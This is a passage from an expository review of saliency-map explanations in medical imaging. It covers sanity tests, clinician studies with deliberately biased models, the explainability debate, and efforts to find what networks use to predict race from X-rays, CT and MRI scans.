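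XRAI, the best method on location and repeatability, failed the weight randomisation test on both collections. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version. It may have passed here because Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that roughly redraws the picture can easily meet this standard.

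### A bad map or a different model

A saliency map can miss the lesion and still be right about the model. If a classifier detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain, a faithful map highlights the drain and gets a score near zero. Saporta's team note that poor scores in their own results can come from a bad map of a sound model, an accurate map of a model that relies on a shortcut, or faults in both. They conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a model uses.

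When a Grad-CAM map for support devices misses a tube, it is hard to tell whether the map is wrong. Grad-CAM may be too coarse for a thin tube. But the network could also have learned that patients with tubes tend to have X-rays taken in bed, and could recognise such X-rays by their overall look. The map would then be correct to highlight something other than the tube.

Some of the evidence suggests that the methods are at fault. When Arun and colleagues gave the pneumonia network random weights, the SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients maps located the disease better than they had for the trained network. Plain integrated gradients and guided backpropagation showed no significant difference. Any success these four methods had at locating pneumonia therefore can't be credited to what the network had learned.

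Other evidence suggests that maps can disagree with doctors because of the model itself. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), maps of networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, often highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, where doctors look too. This held only for diseased eyes in the researchers' own collection. On images from elsewhere, the networks were less accurate and the maps no longer agreed with medical criteria. Saporta's team likewise found that Grad-CAM overlapped more with the radiologists' outlines when the network was more confident, though the rank correlation was only 0.29.

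Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans and found that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. But in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM reached an average IoU of 0.72 on 912 lung images, and the brightest point on its maps hit the tumour in 91% of cases. The networks, scans and tumours all differed, so the scores can't show whether Grad-CAM itself worked better in the lung study.

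### Learning to predict a model

Maps might help people even if they don't match any outline. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this by measuring how well people who had seen a model's maps could predict what it would do next. This avoids asking people whether they like or trust an explanation, which they may do for bad reasons.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps. Some saw maps in the study phase and some saw only predictions. A control group saw maps of what stands out in the picture, computed without the model.

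In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' demonstration. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The last task used a standard ImageNet network that often confuses two species of fox. The score is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of those who saw only predictions, so values above 1 mean that the maps helped:

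| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no model involved | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With the huskies and wolves, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time by the last round, against 63% for those without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant gains. The gains were smaller on the leaves, where only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no maps, and no method helped with the foxes.

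Colin and colleagues found that scores from a deletion test did not predict which maps would help people. In the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the methods that did best on deletion helped least. The visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor. Snow and grass look different, so a map that highlights the background makes the rule nearly obvious. Two foxes have similar ears, and a map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters.

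This fits the distinction between which part of an image a model uses and which property of that part it uses, but three tasks are too few to settle it. The fox task also differed in other ways, and the ImageNet network may follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples, in which case any explanation might have failed. Still, the husky result is the clearest evidence that people can learn something true about a model from saliency maps, and the shortcut in that task occupied a separate part of the picture.

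### Biased advice, with and without maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a map helps clinicians reject bad AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes in each case.

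They judged two patients on their own and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers assigned about half the clinicians at random to see heat maps as well. Without any help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

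| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the maps recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps could have undone more than half of the harm, but the study is not good evidence that they did. The benefit of adding maps to the standard model is also uncertain, because the two intervals overlap widely.

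Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps for the biased models highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and that the research team expected clinicians to notice. An example in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray with the bones highlighted and the lungs dark. The team had trained that model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so the highlighting was probably accurate. Most of the drop in clinicians' accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed a disease that the patient did not have.

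Better attribution methods would not fix this failure, since the maps already highlighted the right place. What they left out was the property. A clinician who sees bright vertebrae still has to work out that bone density reflects age and that the model treats old age as pneumonia. A sentence stating that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better, but the study did not test one. (In Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 users, maps had made people only slightly more doubtful of faulty dog classifiers.)

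The participants were not radiologists, who might read the maps more critically. They also took part online, where a mistake harms nobody.

### Other studies with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the explanations were attribution maps, and Grad-CAM was the most common method. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. However, the median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated just eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

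The review's count of improved decisions also mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. In one study that the review lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. The review counts the whole rise to 88.5% as a success, but the maps added only 0.8 points, which was not significant.

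The 2026 lung study has a similar problem. Its three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they read the same images first without the maps and then with them, so familiarity with the images may have helped. A bright spot on a nodule also shows radiologists that the model predicted cancer there, and a plain arrow might have helped just as much. To separate these effects, a study would need a group that sees the model's prediction without a map.

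One of the better studies in the review put a model with Grad-CAM maps into the daily work of 45 emergency physicians. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

Only six of the 51 studies directly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found that explanations made clinicians safer, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians question the model, such as arguments for opposing diagnoses. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that researchers had deliberately made it get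 wrong.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, happened to use a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands, which makes their study informative about errors. Student and qualified radiographers, the people who take X-rays, first judged the images without AI feedback, then saw Grad-CAM maps and finally the model's diagnosis. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong. Trust fell over the course of the study, which was reasonable given how often the model failed, but a general loss of trust doesn't help a radiographer pick out the wrong predictions.

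A more modest use of the maps is to flag predictions that may be wrong. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025) reports that the heat maps of wrong predictions on breast ultrasound often missed the important features inside the tumour. The researchers told radiologists to be careful when a map highlighted areas beyond the tumour's edge or was mostly blue, the colour for low values. Such a rule can work even if the maps are not faithful, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system that highlighted punctuation when it was wrong, but it needs evidence that odd maps and wrong predictions go together on new patients. The study compared radiologists with and without the whole system, so its results don't show what the rule contributed.

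### The false-hope argument

Two years before Jabbour and colleagues published their results, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods can't support decisions about individual patients. They argued that a doctor looking at one patient's map usually can't tell whether it makes sense, so she falls back on intuition. They accept that explanations may be useful for studying a model's general behaviour.

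A simple example shows why the number of maps matters. Suppose that one map in five is misleading, in no particular pattern. A developer who sees a hospital marker highlighted in 300 of 1,000 maps has good reason to suspect the marker, and can erase it to check. A doctor who has a single map doesn't know whether hers is one of the misleading ones. If it highlights the lung, she will probably feel reassured either way. (The example is kind to the developer, because the errors of real methods do follow patterns. Some highlight whatever stands out, and then a thousand maps can all mislead in the same way.)

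Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want people to rely on rigorous validation for what they now expect from explanations. That means testing the model on new patients, both at the hospitals that supplied its training data and elsewhere. They also caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, argue that a post-hoc explanation leaves people with the impression that they understand the black box better, when they have learned little about how it works. They call this "ersatz understanding". *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may mistake an association the model has found for a cause of the disease. Critics of explainability often point out that a drug's label doesn't have to explain how the drug works, as long as trials show that it does.

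### Replies from the defenders

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer these criticisms one by one in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agree that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that a hospital can demand both rather than choose between them. They also reject the comparison with drugs, and think a complex diagnostic model is more like an X-ray machine. Only specialists may operate those machines, because someone has to understand how they can fail.

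One reply to the complaint that people misread explanations is that many researchers misuse p-values, and nobody takes that as a reason to abandon significance testing. On this view, the remedy is training. This is fair in principle, and regulators already require training for many medical devices. But the argument needs evidence that trained clinicians do better with heat maps, and the maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study were meant to be obvious without training.

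In answer to the argument about individual patients, Cinà and colleagues defend the use of explanations at the bedside, but their defence applies mainly to tables of measurements and gives little support to saliency maps. Each input in a health record has a meaning of its own, so if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible. A pixel has no such meaning. They write that when a map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place.

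*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues for explanations because patients can make an informed choice only if their doctors can discuss the reasons for a recommendation, and because doctors may be liable for following a model they could not question. The article calls for explanations that let a physician reconstruct which factors decided the output, and finds all present approaches somewhat unsatisfactory. These are reasons to want good explanations, but they don't show that heat maps are good enough, and a misleading map could leave a patient less well informed than no map.

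The case for giving explanations to developers and auditors is stronger. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and Cinà and colleagues point out that an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial begins. Validation at new hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there, as DeGrave and colleagues warned. Saliency maps have helped researchers find shortcuts before, such as the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

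Developers can also use a method that is often wrong, because they can test what it suggests. If a map leads them to suspect a marker that the model ignores, they can erase the marker and see that the predictions stay the same, which might take an afternoon. A doctor who doubts a map has no quick way to edit the X-ray and run the model again while her patient waits for a diagnosis.

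## Saliency maps of models that predict race from medical scans

A saliency map helps developers only if it gives them something to test. The maps of the race models provided nothing to test, although the networks were clearly using something in the scans and a large team of radiologists and computer scientists was trying to identify it.

### How well the networks predict race

Gichoya and colleagues wanted to explain why programs that diagnose chest X-rays make different errors for different racial groups. Earlier research had found that such programs wrongly label Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones, even though the programs receive only the image. One possible reason was that the programs could recognise a patient's race from the scan.

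Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. Their labels are the races that patients reported. They distinguish race from genetic ancestry and note that people vary more within races than between them. A model that predicts race may therefore use anything that differs on average between the groups, such as body build, illness or the way hospitals take the images.

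Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (from Boston), CheXpert (from Stanford) and one from Emory University in Atlanta, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients in total. The researchers also used mammograms of 27,160 patients, chest CT scans of 1,326 from three sources, neck X-rays of 997 and hand X-rays of 691. The share of Black patients ranged from 5% to 72% across the datasets. Only the chest X-rays included enough Asian patients, so for the other scans the networks chose between Black and White. The researchers left out groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans. They also left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that label in different ways.

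They trained ordinary networks, with no special design for the task. These are the AUCs:

| Scans | New patients from the same collection | Patients from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

For CT, the network judged each slice separately, and averaging its predictions over a patient's slices raised the AUC from 0.92 to 0.96.

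The results in the last column make a purely local shortcut unlikely, because a network that relied on one hospital's text tag would have failed at the others. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location also did well. However, a cue that many hospitals share would survive both tests, as some of the COVID-19 classifiers' shortcuts did.

These results conflict with a 2020 study by Jabbour and others, in which a model predicted race from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients with an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the low score, because the network was trained mostly on other datasets and only its final layers were adjusted to these patients. They could not check this because they had no access to the data.

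### Explanations that do not need the image

If patients of different races differed in weight or in their diseases, a network could use these differences to predict race. The team therefore tried to predict race from the recorded facts alone:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 at most |

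All of these are far below what the networks achieved with the images. The networks also did well within each range of body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and on patients whose X-rays showed no disease (0.91 to 0.95).

However, when the team trained a network on data in which the races had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. The article lists this result without discussing it. Balancing the diseases usually means discarding many images, so a smaller training set may be part of the reason, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

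These tests are better at ruling out the recorded measurements as an explanation than at ruling out physical differences those measurements miss. For example, two patients with the same body-mass index can carry fat in different places, and an X-ray shows some of that difference. Gichoya and colleagues say a combination of such features could explain part of the networks' success.

### The search for a location

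According to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, the team made the saliency maps by applying Grad-CAM to random test images from seven datasets: the three chest X-ray collections, one set of CT scans, the mammograms, and the hand and neck X-rays. For the chest X-rays, they made maps for each race and for both correct and incorrect predictions. Five radiologists looked through the maps and found no part of the anatomy that stood out consistently.

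This was a fairly weak test because it used one method, the maps were judged by eye, and Grad-CAM's grid for the chest X-rays had only 7 × 7 or 10 × 10 cells. People looking at individual examples could easily have missed a modest difference between the average maps of Black and White patients.

The team also tested whether the highlighted regions mattered. They drew the smallest rectangle that contained all of a map's highlighted pixels, blacked it out and ran the original network again. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The fall suggests the highlighted regions contained something the network used. But networks generally do worse on damaged images, so without the same test on randomly placed rectangles, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from hiding those particular regions.

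In another experiment, they divided each MIMIC-CXR image into nine equal patches and trained new networks, either with one patch blacked out or with a single patch enlarged to full size. Blacking out a patch made almost no difference. Whichever one was missing, the AUC for telling White patients from the others was 0.90 or 0.91. With a single patch, Banerjee and colleagues report these AUCs, arranged as the patches lie in the image:

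| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The published article concludes that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole. This is true of the top row, which usually shows the shoulders, collarbones and tops of the lungs, but overstated for the other rows. The table also shows that the upper part of the chest is clearly more informative than the lower part, a pattern the radiologists did not see in the maps.

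Because these networks were new, the experiment, like ROAR, doesn't show which parts of an image a network trained on whole images uses. A test on one that was trained on whole images had a similar result, though. It reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 when shown only the lungs and 0.85 to 0.87 when shown everything except the lungs, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for the full image. On the CT scans, the network did about equally well on slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest.

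### The search for a property

The signal might have been a kind of pattern instead of a place in the image. Any image is the sum of a coarse part, which holds broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and a fine part, which holds edges and texture. For example, the row of pixels 10, 12, 10, 12, 50, 52, 50, 52 is the sum of the coarse row 11, 11, 11, 11, 51, 51, 51, 51 and the fine row −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. A low-pass filter keeps only the coarse part, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine part.

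Gichoya and colleagues filtered the MIMIC-CXR images to different degrees and trained new networks on the filtered images. With low-pass filters, the networks kept their performance until the images were visibly blurred. With high-pass filters, the networks still did well on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays.

The preprint adds filters that keep or remove a band in between. The finest band tested gave an AUC of 0.75 on its own. Removing nearly all of the middle range, which left only the coarsest and finest detail, gave 0.82. Networks trained on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels reached 0.63 to 0.66. So every level of detail contained some information about race, and no single level was essential.

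Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray, so the researchers tested whether the networks relied on bone brightness. They capped every pixel at 60% of full brightness, so that pixels at 70% and 90% both became 60%. Networks trained on these images still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. The cap removes differences among the brightest pixels, but the shape and width of the bones remain visible, and thin or faint bones may be too dark for the cap to affect. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check how much bone was left.

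Gichoya and colleagues call the patch experiments, the comparison of CT slices and the saliency maps "non-contributory", a medical term for a test that does not help with the diagnosis. That is a little harsh as a description of the patch experiments, which showed that the signal is widespread and that much of it is duplicated. The saliency maps alone could not have shown this, because a highlighted region that differs from patient to patient could mean that the network uses different places, that the same evidence is present in many places, or that the method is unreliable.

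### When the signal is everywhere

Two simple models show why a map can be calculated correctly and still be useless for such a signal. In the first, the score is the average brightness of the image:

S(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n) / n

Making any pixel slightly brighter raises the score by the same amount, so every entry of the gradient is 1/n. The gradient map is accurate, but it is a uniform grey for every patient, and a radiologist would probably conclude that the method had failed.

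Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiply each pixel's value by its average gradient. If a model's score is the mean brightness of n pixels, that gradient is 1/n, so each pixel gets x_i/n. Suppose an image has only four pixels, with a brightness of 0.9 on a rib, 0.6 on the heart, and 0.3 and 0.2 on the lungs. The score is 0.5, and the attributions are 0.225, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5 as completeness requires. These are the pixel values divided by four, so rescaling them for display reproduces the X-ray.

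A viewer who saw the rib highlighted might conclude that the model relies on bone, although it treats all pixels alike. With occlusion, covering the rib with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, but covering the darkest pixel with the same grey raises it to 0.575, so the lung would appear to be evidence against the prediction. A viewer who did not already suspect that the model uses average brightness would not learn it from any of the three maps. The example is relevant to the race models because later studies that altered the scans traced part of the signal to brightness and to how hospitals acquire the images.

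In the second model, each of nine patches gets its own score for the evidence it contains, and the model's output is the highest of these:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

If all nine patches score 0.8, covering any one of them, or even any eight, leaves the output at 0.8. An occlusion map made by covering one patch at a time is therefore blank, even though the nine patches contain all the information the model uses.

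The gradient has the opposite problem because it falls entirely on one patch. In a real scan the patches would differ slightly, say 0.81 for one and 0.80 for the others, and very small changes would affect the output only through the patch with the highest value. In the next patient, a different patch may have the highest value, and the highlight would move there. Someone comparing many of these maps would see a clear bright spot in each but no consistent location, much like what the radiologists reported. Shapley values would divide the credit almost equally among the nine patches, so the map would be nearly flat.

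Covering more and more of the image can distinguish a model that uses the average brightness of nine patches from one that uses the maximum. If the patches are equally bright, blacking out each one lowers the average by a ninth of its original value, while the maximum stays the same until the last patch is covered. The race models are probably somewhere in between, because their performance fell but did not collapse when the researchers covered part of the image.

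### Nobody could recognise the answer

Even a good map would have been hard to check, because no radiologist knows what race looks like on an X-ray. When a map highlighted the copyright tag on the horse pictures, people understood at once what the classifier was doing. If a map had highlighted the collarbone on an X-ray, radiologists could not have told whether it reflected the bone's density, its shape, the patient's posture or the exposure of the film.

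The same ignorance makes it hard to supervise programs that diagnose disease. In the preprint, a new final layer was trained to predict race from the unchanged internal features of a network that had been trained only to detect disease. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.84 for White and 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the network encodes race, but not that its diagnoses depend on it. If they did, and the network made more errors for one group, a radiologist could not tell by looking at the scan. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that human oversight is of limited use against this problem.

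### Eight methods on one race model

The original study used only Grad-CAM, so a better method might have found the region. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, including Gichoya, 2025) applied eight methods to a network that predicts race from chest X-rays.

Each map went through two tests. The first kept only the highlighted region and checked whether the network could still predict race. The second removed that region and checked whether the network failed. When the region covered 30% of the image, only RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) passed both tests. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and runs the network on each version. A pixel's importance is the network's average score on the versions where that pixel is visible.

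This result limits how far the second model above can apply. If nine patches were equally informative, keeping any one would preserve the prediction, but removing three would not change it, so no map covering only three patches could pass both tests. RISE's success suggests that the evidence this network used was at least partly concentrated. But RISE builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, as both tests do, so its success may partly come from finding the places where a hole most disrupts the network's prediction.

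Even if a region passes both tests, we don't know which of its properties the network uses to predict race. Konate and colleagues suggest that the network may sometimes use low-level features of the image. They recommend caution with saliency maps in medicine because there is no ground truth to compare them with.

### Heart scans, where the maps pointed somewhere

The maps worked better on magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the heart. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) studied programs that trace the outline of the heart less accurately for some racial groups. To find out how the images differ between groups, they took scans of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched by age and sex, from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a network to predict race from a single slice, and it was right 95.9% of the time.

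They then inspected a Grad-CAM map for every test image. The strongest highlight was on the heart in only 6% of them. In 42% it was on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin. In 50% it was on image artefacts, including "ghosts", which are faint copies of the skin and fat that repeat at regular intervals across the picture. The remaining 2% had no clear highlight.

The maps suggested that the signal lies mostly outside the heart, and this could be tested. The team trained new networks on images that contained only the heart region, and others on images in which the heart was blurred:

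| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Hand-drawn outlines of the heart, without the image | 74.2% |
| Cropped to the heart | 55.4% |

With two equal groups, guessing would be right half the time. Blurring the heart lowered accuracy only slightly, while cropping the image to the heart lowered it almost to chance. Both results are consistent with the saliency maps.

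However, the 55.4% for the cropped images probably understates how much information about race the heart contains. The cropped images show the whole heart, yet the outlines alone gave 74.2%. Either the outlines were informative because they show where the heart sits in the picture, which cropping hides, or the network could not learn to use the information in the small cropped images.

It is also unclear which property outside the heart the network used. Fat is a reasonable guess, because the Black participants had a higher average body-mass index, 28.6 compared with 26.9. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 55.4% when they matched the participants for body-mass index as well. But this is exactly the figure for the cropped images, and such a large fall would be surprising. By a rough calculation, someone who knew only a participant's body-mass index would guess race correctly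 about 57% of the time, because the index varies so widely within each group. Matching for it should not by itself lower the network's accuracy from 96% to 55%.

The network could also have used the artefacts to recognise roughly when a scan was made. By chance, the White participants had been scanned in earlier years on average, and Lee and colleagues suggest that small changes in the scanning procedure may have changed the artefacts. The team repeated its experiments on outlining the heart with participants matched by year and found the same bias, but this does not test whether the race model used the year.

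Here Grad-CAM highlighted the right area but did not identify the cue. The task was easier than with the chest X-rays, because a coarse grid is enough to show whether the signal lies inside or outside one organ in the middle of the picture. The result was also of some practical use. Training the outlining programs on images cropped to the heart narrowed but did not close the gap in accuracy between Black and White participants.

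### Ranking regions across a whole dataset

Someone who looks at maps one at a time may miss a weak pattern that many of them share. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with brain MRI scans in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*. Their networks predicted race from three datasets, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.97 to 0.99 for White people and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black people. The team also trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease, some on fairly balanced data and others on data in which the disease was linked to sex or race. Grad-CAM maps of these networks showed no obvious common pattern.

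They therefore aligned every map to an atlas that divides the brain into named regions, ranked the regions by their average brightness in each map, and averaged the ranks over all patients to get one ranking per network. They then subtracted the balanced network's ranking from the biased network's ranking, and also from the ranking of the network that predicts race or sex. If the two differences are similar, the bias has pushed the disease network towards the regions that carry information about race or sex.

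The correlation between the differences was 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, but for race it was 0.32 with one type of network and 0.08 with another. The weaker result for race is unsurprising, because the collection included too few Black patients for Achara and colleagues to make the race data as unbalanced as the sex data.

The correlations are also less impressive than they look. Both differences subtract the same ranking, and this alone makes them correlate. If the three rankings were unrelated and equally spread out, the expected correlation would be 0.5, which is higher than the 0.32 found for race. When the team ran a test to allow for this effect, only three of the six comparisons were significant, one of them for race.

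In December 2025, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replaced the subtraction with a better calculation and called the method OSCAR (ordinal scoring correlations for attribution representations). It needs three networks: the disease model under audit, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model that predicts the sensitive attribute, such as sex. It works as follows:

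1. Compute a saliency map for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into the same regions, for example the squares of a grid, and rank the regions in each map.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Find the part of the audited model's ranking that the baseline's ranking does not predict, and do the same for the sensitive attribute model.
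5. Calculate the correlation between these two remainders, called the partial correlation.

An example with four regions shows what step 4 does. A rank of 1 means most important:

| Region | Baseline | Audited model | Sex model | Remainder, audited model | Remainder, sex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

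The best straight-line prediction of the audited model's rank from the baseline's is 1 + 0.6 × the baseline's rank. For region B this is 2.2, but the actual rank is 1, so the remainder is −1.2. The baseline does not help predict the sex model's ranks, so their remainders are their distances from the average of 2.5. The two columns of remainders are proportional, so the partial correlation is 1. Compared with the baseline, the audited model gives more weight to B and D, the two regions that the sex model ranks highest. Unrelated rankings would give a partial correlation near zero, not 0.5.

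The team tested OSCAR on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. They built training sets that linked blond hair to women in the faces and fluid around the lungs to sex in the X-rays. In the most biased sets, only 50 of 10,000 images went against the link. The partial correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces and from 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays. In a third test, on brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89.

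As the researchers added images that went against the link, the correlations fell, as they should if they measure reliance on the shortcut. For faces they became negative, and for X-rays they mostly dropped towards zero. Achara and colleagues interpret this as the difference between a local and a diffuse cue. Signs of gender sit in particular parts of a face, such as the area around the mouth, and a model that no longer relies on them can use other parts instead. On an X-ray, signs of sex such as the shadow of breast tissue are spread out, so there is no single area for the model to stop using. The researchers say this interpretation is uncertain, partly because the fluid does not always appear in the same place, and one of the two types of network seemed to use more local cues on the X-rays than the other.

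An intervention gives better support. The researchers weakened the biased models' internal features in the regions that OSCAR had linked to the shortcut and strengthened them in the regions linked to the task. They then measured accuracy on the combination of label and sex or gender where the model did worst. For faces, it rose from 21% to 75% with one type of network and from 17% to 38% with the other. For X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% with the first type and fell slightly with the second. Applying the same adjustments in random places helped much less on the faces. The difference between faces and X-rays fits the idea that the cue was local in the faces and diffuse in the X-rays, because weakening a few regions removes only a cue that is confined to them.

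None of these tests involved race, so nobody knows yet whether OSCAR can locate or characterise a race signal in chest X-rays. The method also depends on the quality of the maps it ranks, as its developers acknowledge. If the highlight moves from patch to patch between patients, as in the example with the maximum, all regions get similar median ranks, which leaves almost no variation to correlate.

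## Altering the scans to find what race models use

Saliency maps could not show whether the race models relied on brightness, body shape or the way hospitals take X-rays. Researchers have learned more by changing the scans and measuring how well a network still predicts race. A property carries information about race if the network can predict race from that property alone, and the network needs the property if it fails once the property is removed. Gichoya and colleagues had used filters and patches to show that many parts of the image carry this information and that no single part is necessary. Later studies tested more specific cues.

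### Counting shades of grey

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could identify race without seeing any anatomy. They replaced each of 298,827 chest X-rays, from three American academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR, with a list of the percentage of the image in each shade of grey. The list contains no shapes or positions, because a row of pixels with the values 10, 200, 10, 200 gives the same list as the row 10, 10, 200, 200. The models had to tell Black patients from White patients, or from everyone else. The best AUC was 0.77, from a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A simple neural network reached 0.69.

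A saliency map would be as useless here as for the model that scored average brightness. It would give all pixels of the same shade the same value, so it would look like the original X-ray in different colours.

The percentages can still reflect the patient's body. Lungs are dark on an X-ray, so larger lungs mean more dark pixels, and a thick layer of fat adds grey ones. A different exposure shifts all the shades. An AUC of 0.77 shows that the shades carry information about race, but that information could come from the patient or the machine.

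Networks given the whole image don't seem to need these percentages to recognise race. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, prepared all their X-rays with histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's pixels about evenly over the grey scale, so every image ends up with roughly the same percentages. Their networks still recognised race with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.95. Equalisation keeps the order of the shades, so a rib that was brighter than the lung remains brighter. The networks could have used such contrasts or the shapes themselves.

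### Bending and shrinking the images

Wang and colleagues randomly distorted 194,359 X-rays of 44,953 patients from MIMIC-CXR to make race harder to recognise. They rotated images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. When they trained and tested new networks on the distorted images, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.71 for identifying Asian patients, from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.95 to 0.82 for White patients.

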